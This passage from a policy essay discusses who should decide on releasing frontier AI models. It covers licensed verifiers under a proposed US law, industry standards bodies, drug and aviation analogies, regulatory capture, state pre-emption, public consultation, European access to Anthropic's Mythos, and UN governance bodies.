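The judgment the verifier has to make is more troubling. A developer passes if its safeguards make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this net-benefit rule, the verifier has to decide how much benefit, such as new cures, justifies how much danger. In *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because good practice will change. That is a sound reason to let experts choose the tests, but a poor one for letting a company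 hired by the developer choose the acceptable level of risk, even if officials have approved the company's methods. Congress could set that level itself and delegate the testing.

The bill sets a stricter baseline. Information does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives them too.

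States developed some of these ideas earlier. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have made it harder for injured people to win compensation, even if the certifier had been too lenient. Anthropic rejects such protection in its framework.

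AB 1405, another Californian bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed people to report auditors' misconduct to it. Such a register helps customers find out who an auditor is, but it doesn't test whether the auditor can recognise a dangerous model.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* considers this requirement the main difference between SB 315 and the similar laws in California and New York, and notes that Obernolte and Trahan built on it when they drafted their federal plan.

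### A standards body run with industry

Demis Hassabis has proposed an oversight body that would be a partnership between companies and government. The closest American precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve its rules and can overturn its penalties.

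Such a body can pay engineers more than a ministry can, and it can revise a test in weeks. Companies may also tell it about a failed safeguard that they would hide from a prosecutor.

Gabriela Ramos worries about who would finance the body. For example, if five companies contribute voluntarily and one provides 40% of the budget, that company can threaten to leave whenever it dislikes a proposed standard. A compulsory levy set by law would remove that threat, but companies would still have influence because they lend experts to the body and know more than the officials who approve its rules.

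A levy does not answer her deeper objection to letting those who profit from AI decide the acceptable level of risk. Having the standards body design tests and a publicly accountable regulator set the limits could answer it. The stockbrokers' example supports this division of work, because the government can reject their rules. If the standards body's members could approve their own limits, the arrangement would still be self-regulation.

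### What medicines and aircraft can teach

Drug approval is a useful model for AI regulators. The company must show that a medicine is safe and effective, and it tests the medicine on a few people before testing it on thousands. Officials see the raw results as well as the company's summary, and they keep collecting reports of harm after approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended in *Safe before sale* (2023) that regulators of the most capable AI models adopt much of this approach.

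Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful. They identify several places where the fit is weak:

- It is hard to define the product.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms.
- The risks can spread from one place to another.
- Many different actors build, adapt and use a model.

A medicine has a fixed formula and a stated purpose, such as lowering blood pressure, so a trial can show whether it works. A general-purpose model has no such purpose. The nearest equivalent in medicine is a doctor prescribing a drug for a condition the FDA never reviewed it for, but doctors are trained professionals who treat one patient at a time, while anyone with an account can find a new use for a chatbot.

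Most of a medicine's side effects fall on the person who takes it, who can read the leaflet and refuse, whereas a model used for hacking harms people who never agreed to use it. AI models are also harder to test than medicines. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000. But a model that fails once in 1,000 conversations would fail 100,000 times a day if people had 100 million conversations with it daily. Attackers also search for these failures and share the ones they find, while patients don't try to provoke rare side effects.

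Drug approval also moves more slowly than AI development. Amodei writes in the same essay that a medicine typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and complains that AI will soon overload it. An AI model would be obsolete long before then. A review of 30 or 60 days suits the industry better, though it is too short to observe harms that develop slowly.

Aviation is a better model for regulating products that change after approval. The FAA certifies a design, and a manufacturer needs approval to alter it. Airlines inspect and maintain each aircraft, and the FAA can ground a whole fleet. A separate agency investigates accidents, so the people who approved the aircraft don't judge their own work. AI regulation could copy all of this, including the separate investigative agency, which most of the American proposals lack.

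Boeing's 737 MAX shows how such a system can fail. The company had the aircraft certified as a new version of an older one, although it had added software that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Regulators then grounded the fleet, for 20 months in the United States. An AI developer could likewise present a much more capable model as a minor update, so the definition of a substantial change matters as much as the first review.

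Unlike an aircraft, a model can also gain new abilities and become more dangerous when users connect it to better tools, even if its developer changes nothing. The FDA's rules for medical devices that contain AI offer a partial solution. They let a manufacturer describe planned updates in advance, with the tests each must pass, and then make them without a new review. A model regulator could do the same for improved filters but require a new review for new tools or the release of weights.

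Analogies to industries such as aviation may understate AI's risks. Amodei thinks AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. If it does, he would want stricter rules than the ones he proposes now.

### Capture, barriers to entry and thin expertise

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. Its officials may hope for jobs in that industry, and they depend on it for information. Fees from drug companies pay for most of the FDA's drug reviews. Defenders of regulation reply that the danger of capture should be managed, because without a regulator the companies would decide alone. Cooling-off periods, pooled funding and published reasons for decisions help, and courts can force an agency to enforce its own rules.

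Politicians can capture a regulator too. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security and have to consult that official before making a finding, but could ignore the advice. Written findings and court review would limit favouritism in orders to restrict a model, but they would do little when the Secretary chose not to act against a friendly company's model. Anthropic proposes that an agency hold all models of equal capability to the same standard. For such a rule to work, someone would need the right to complain when the agency did nothing.

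Regulation can also keep new companies out. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. To address this, the FRONTIER Act exempts smaller developers, including ordinary start-ups, from most of its duties, which apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

A drawback of that answer is that a small company can also build a dangerous model, especially one trained on virus research. Training will probably get cheaper too. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so models could become more dangerous while fewer of them counted as frontier models. Anthropic suggests moving over time to a capability threshold, under which a small developer would face heavy duties only if its model had a dangerous skill.

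An agency also needs people who understand the models. Congress has never formally authorised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The June draft would have authorised it and allowed it $100 million a year for three years. The bill that followed in July has no such budget. It lets the new Under Secretary charge developers for the cost of registering them but provides no money for examining verifiers or preparing emergency orders. This weakness is the main complaint in the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

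Gottheimer chose the NSA because he thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The agency knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, but it would also have to assess biological weapons risks, where its expertise is less obvious. It also breaks into foreign computers, so it could use the flaws a new model finds and has a reason to leave some of them unrepaired. A civilian agency could lead the review and borrow the NSA's specialists for the cyber tests.

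The shortage of experts is a better reason to start by regulating a few models and a few dangers than to leave everything to developers. Regulators rarely gain expertise in a subject they have no duty to regulate.

### Federal law and the states

Companies dislike following different rules in each state, and a federal law can override, or "pre-empt", state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

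Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, argued that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would hold back American companies while doing little for consumers. She has a point about frontier models, which developers sell everywhere in the same form. Fifty different tests for the same virus-design skill would take up experts' time without making anyone much safer.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the June draft the best federal plan yet for frontier safety, but thought its override of state laws was so broad that it would do more harm than good. The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower, but it has no end date. States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning safety disclosures, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and apply their general laws.

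The meaning of "new" duties is also unclear. The bill could leave existing state laws alone, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) states that the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If it cancels them, there could be a gap before federal requirements apply, because the override has no delay, whereas developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework and get their first audit. The largest companies might not need a verifier for 18 months or more, because the department has 180 days to write the licensing rules and the companies then have a year from the first licence.

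Congress could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect. Anthropic would go further, letting federal law override state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and only for the safety functions the federal law covers. This would also let states keep testing new rules, which has already proved useful, since the federal audit requirement began in Illinois.

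## What say the public and people abroad should have

An American law on AI releases could affect how easily criminals get into a Polish hospital's computers, even though the hospital's patients and staff generally can't vote in US elections. Under the affected-interests principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle doesn't specify how strongly a decision must affect someone to give them a say, or whether a say means a vote, a chance to speak or only a right to hear the reasons.

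### Affected how much?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick tested the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them with the example of a woman who has four suitors. Her choice will change all their lives, but none of them gets a vote on whom she marries. The example doesn't support an AI company that claims the same freedom to release a model that helps thieves steal a patient's records. Unlike the suitors, who had no right to marry the woman, the patient already had a right to keep those records private.

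*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), by Robert Goodin, identifies another difficulty with the principle. Who is affected depends on what is decided, so nobody can list the voters beforehand. Goodin concluded that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving almost everybody a vote on almost everything. Frontier AI comes close to this extreme because an attacker can use a model against people in any country.

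A narrower principle gives a say only to people who must obey the decision. It would include the French student in Boston who lost Fable 5 because of her nationality, since she was subject to a US order and could not vote in US elections. But it leaves out some of the people the decision could harm most, such as a family whose water supply is attacked, because they do not have to obey the decision.

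Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. Suppose an early release would save 9 million people $10 each but cost 100,000 patients an average of $1,000 each. The patients would lose by 90 to 1 if each person had one vote, but would win by 100 million to 90 million if each person had one vote per dollar at stake.

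However, someone would have to estimate these stakes, and everyone would gain by exaggerating their own. The vote would also become, in effect, a net-benefit calculation. A rougher version seems more workable, giving people who face serious harm a stronger right to object than people who face an inconvenience.

### The decider, the limit and the model

The kind of say people should have also depends on what they are deciding. Voters can elect and remove the politicians who appoint a regulator. But each vote also has to cover taxes, wars and schools, so an election can't show how much risk of an epidemic voters would let the winners accept.

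That limit is a question of values, so a legislature can set it, perhaps after hearing from a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose the assembly's members by lot to resemble the population, and the members hear evidence before making recommendations.

Judging whether a particular model stays within the limit takes tests, expertise and sometimes secrecy. A referendum on each model would mostly measure what people thought of its developer. For these decisions, the public needs published reasons and a way to appeal. If a model raises a question that nobody considered when setting the limit, the regulator should send that question back to the legislature or the assembly.

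People abroad have a much stronger claim to be heard on the limit on danger from AI than to elect the officials who set it. In setting the limit, the officials decide how much danger to impose on people abroad, but they also decide many things that do not affect them.

### What organisers have tried

In 2019, British researchers held two five-day citizens' juries of 18 people each and asked the jurors to weigh an AI system's accuracy against its ability to explain its decisions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports that jurors preferred accuracy for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. People without technical training could therefore set different conditions for different uses.

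In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council asked 50 people what is acceptable in the use of technologies such as face recognition. They wanted stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards for designing and deploying the technology. This comes closer to a deployment criterion than the other exercises here, although they left others to set the precise standards.

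In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced information and time to question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one with Meta in 2023 on how AI chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that use a person's past conversations or act like humans, provided users know.

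OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own experiments that year. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One team, the Meaning Alignment Institute, asked 500 Americans which values a chatbot should follow on divisive subjects such as abortion. It reported that 89% considered the result fair, even if their own value wasn't the one the group judged wisest. OpenAI then set up a team to collect public input. In 2025 the company compared the views of over 1,000 people with its written rules for its models' behaviour, and changed some of the rules.

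Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. Anthropic later took one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models.

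| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Who could set the result aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' juries, 2019 | 36 in Britain | Accuracy or explanations | Any regulator or developer |
| Biometrics council, 2020 | 50 in Britain | Acceptable uses of biometrics | Government and users of the technology |
| Deliberative poll, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Chatbots' behaviour | Meta |
| OpenAI grant project, 2023 | 500 in the United States | Values for divisive questions | OpenAI |
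| Anthropic experiment, 2023 | About 1,000 in the United States | Principles for a chatbot | Anthropic |

The companies asked the public how a model should talk, but not whether to release it or how much danger was acceptable, and they kept the final decision. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can write usable rules, but they provide no evidence that a company would obey a rule that prevented a launch. Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly with the power to set the pace of AI, which would give the public much more power than any of these experiments did.

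### What the midterm polls measured

American voters had a more conventional say at the November 2026 elections. In the exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not their most crucial issue, and that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) conclude that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI.

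*AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a pollster whose firm works for Republicans, found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. Both figures can be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors but name only one as the main reason.

Opposition to data centres was clearer. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 in favour of them. But the reasons mostly had little to do with what AI models can do. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed having a data centre in their community. When the researchers asked about concerns, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% their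 utility bills and 13% distrust of AI or the industry.

The wording of survey questions also matters. In a March survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), 57% thought AI was advancing too fast and only 2% too slowly. Yet 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% pessimistic. A reader might expect the public to support a ban based on the first result alone, but to oppose one based on the second.

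A larger sample would not solve this. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) draws on a poll of tens of thousands of voters with a margin of error of 0.6 points, but even a precise measure of worry does not provide a rule for deployment. A farmer who fears for his water supply and a programmer who fears human extinction may both call AI a major factor. The farmer might gladly let hospitals have a model that finds security flaws, as long as it runs in another county. A release criterion has to specify a capability, its users, the safeguards and the acceptable risk, and none of these polls asked about all four.

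Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event where Buchanan spoke that voters felt the world was "less and less in their control", and that they were not angry about any one thing AI had done. That feeling is a good reason to give them a say, but it does not show how they would use it.

### Public support as a condition

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was both broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and control it, and "strong public buy-in".

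This puts the burden on those who want to build the technology. It also allows for objections other than safety, since people might reject a perfectly controllable machine that took over most of their work. But the statement did not specify who would measure support or how much would be enough.

The institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. In it, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This supports a ban but doesn't help decide when to lift it, because the 64% includes both people who want proof first and people who want a permanent ban.

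The result could depend on whose support is counted. Suppose 70% of 350 million Americans and 80% of 1.4 billion Chinese supported lifting the ban, but only 40% of the other 6.25 billion people in the world did. Both leading AI powers could claim strong support at home, although only 48% of people worldwide supported the change.

A single poll would also be a poor test because support can change within weeks and companies can pay to influence it. Mills notes that Leading the Future, a political network supported by investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with about $100 million in backing. A more reliable test would require a large majority, say two-thirds, in two votes a year apart, after a citizens' assembly had published the arguments on both sides. An independent electoral body could run the votes in each country. Someone would still have to decide whether one country's refusal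 could stop the others.

The statement was about development, but a similar condition could also apply to release. It would suit rare decisions about a whole class of AI better than releases of a new chatbot version every three months.

### Europe's request for Mythos

People outside the United States have had to ask for access to the strongest American models. In April 2026 Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, asked that all institutions get access to Anthropic's Mythos so they could compete on equal terms, according to Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*. Anthropic was then planning to extend access to European and British banks. Reporter.gr reported that in early May EU finance ministers pressed for European firms to get access because they worried that attackers could use the technology against the financial system.

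European demand was part of the earlier dispute over expanding Project Glasswing. Mowshowitz wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that Anthropic wanted to agree to the EU's request but the White House would not allow it. He asked whether the White House's motive was security or a wish to keep Europeans from securing their systems. There is no public evidence of the second motive. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic told the European Commission it needed the government's permission to share the model.

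ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Anthropic's Mythos at the start of June, the first EU body to do so (PYMNTS, *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*, 2026). Days later the US export-control directive cut it off, while some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The European Commission objected that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners got it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026).

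The United States has a reasonable interest in limiting access. Every new user is another possible source of a leak, and a foreign government could use the model to attack American networks. A country may also help its own hospitals first when there is too little computing power for everyone.

These reasons support checking who gets access more than they support a rule based on nationality. A foreign agency with a secure laboratory and a record of repairing software is a safer user than a careless American firm. A three-month wait also affects people who had no part in the decision. If attackers get a comparable model in month two, a European bank starts its repairs a month after the attacks begin, even though its customers are in no less danger than an American bank's.

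Excluding foreigners may also require intrusive checks. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to Mondaq. Foreign customers would have to provide this information under a rule they had no say in.

The EU had some leverage because it could threaten to use its own law. In May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the dispute was about more than access, because Anthropic owed the EU guarantees about the model's risks. Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026) adds that the Commission expected its new powers in August to let it demand access to assess such models. But the power to inspect a model or take it off the market doesn't let a regulator make a foreign company supply it to local banks, and a country with a small market can't credibly threaten to use even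 those powers.

### One country, several allies or everyone

A decision about release could rest with one country, with allies that accept each other's approvals or with an international body.

| Who decides | Who is represented | Who can enforce the decision |
|---|---|---|
| One country | Its own citizens, if it is a democracy | Its regulator and courts, over developers and sales within its reach |
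| Allies that recognise each other's approvals | Citizens of the member countries | Each member in its own market; the developer's home country can also act at the source |
| International body | Its member governments, and their people only as far as the governments speak for them | Member governments, above all those where developers work |

A decision made by one country is the easiest to enforce, but it leaves out the most people. The country could partly correct this by notifying foreign regulators before a release, hearing their objections and giving reasons for any it rejects.

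Under mutual recognition, an AI model approved in one member country can go on sale in the others without a second full review. American and European aviation authorities already rely heavily on each other's work, which avoids much duplicate testing, but either can still do its own review. After the 737 MAX crashes, the Europeans did so and let the aircraft fly again in January 2021, about two months after the Americans.

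Developers may look for the most lenient regulator. Suppose ten allies each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving the same dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can try each ally until one approves the model, it has about a 40% chance of approval. Allies could prevent this by assigning each developer to a fixed regulator and letting the other allies object within 30 days.

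This seems the best of the three for the next few years, because the regulators can share secret test results and act quickly. But a Kenyan hospital would have no more say than it has now. Giving countries outside the alliance a right to submit evidence and get written answers would help, though it would not give them a vote.

An international body could give countries such as Kenya a say, but it would have to choose a voting rule. One vote per country would give a state of 12,000 people the same weight as India, while votes weighted by population would let a few large states dominate. Enforcement would be harder still, because if the body relied on the UN Security Council, the United States and China could each veto action against their own developers.

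### What the United Nations does now

The UN has no power over releases. In August 2025 its member states set up a scientific panel and a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for the panel's 40 members to write one main report a year, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Military AI is outside the remit of both bodies, so neither can examine how an army uses a model that finds security flaws.

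The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2; the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, wanted those countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance.

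In July 2026 the panel published a preliminary report, which identified a problem that any body deciding on AI releases would face. Governments need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory. A fuller report is expected in 2027, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*. McNeil's *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026) objects that a "non-political" panel still makes political choices when it decides what counts as a risk or an opportunity. That is true of any expert body, and it is a reason for the panel to publish those choices.

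Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that more than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa. The participants were a much wider group than the signatories of the White House accord, but the conference lasts at most two days a year and produces a non-binding summary.

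The second Global Dialogue on AI will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Governments still disagree about what such governance should cover and which institutions it needs. In September 2027 they will review the wider digital agreement that led to the panel and the Dialogue, and may decide whether to continue both.

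The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed using the first two Dialogues to develop a global framework for evaluating frontier AI and a way to make national rules work together. Common tests would be a useful first step because countries could compare results while keeping their own limits on risk. China may prefer another forum. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build an alternative set of institutions.

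### Objections to a wider say

Most people know little about frontier models, so a survey can record an opinion they formed a few seconds earlier. Citizens' juries partly address this, since their members spend days hearing evidence before they decide. However, whoever writes the briefing material can influence the outcome. A developer should not choose the experts for a jury that is considering its model, and the jury should be able to call experts itself.

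A majority could also harm a minority. It might withhold a model that helps patients with a rare disease to reduce everyone else's risk slightly, or ban chatbots from discussing an unpopular religion. Legal rights should limit what a vote can decide, and the patients need a way to appeal. Organisers can also look for proposals with support across different groups, as Anthropic's experiment did. This stops one large group from imposing its wishes, but a request that matters only to a small minority may still be left out.

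Public procedures are also slow compared with the release of new models. To allow for this, an assembly could set a risk limit for all models, review it once a year, and leave decisions on individual models to a regulator with a deadline. Consulting people abroad need not take longer if foreign regulators get the test results at the same time as the domestic regulator.

The objection about undemocratic states is harder to answer. According to the Inquirer, a US official said that the United States would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. A government that jails its critics cannot credibly claim that they consent to a release, and it might use a seat on an international body to demand controls on political speech.

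But leaving such governments out would not give their citizens a voice, and an agreement without China would not bind some of the most capable developers. The body could rule only on dangers that democracies and dictatorships both have reason to fear, such as help with biological weapons. It could also take evidence directly from scientists, patients and civil society groups, instead of treating each government as the voice of its country.

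Elected governments do not always share their citizens' priorities. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments put building national AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. The commenters were volunteers, not a representative sample. Citizens' assemblies in several countries, working from the same evidence, would better show whether the difference is real.
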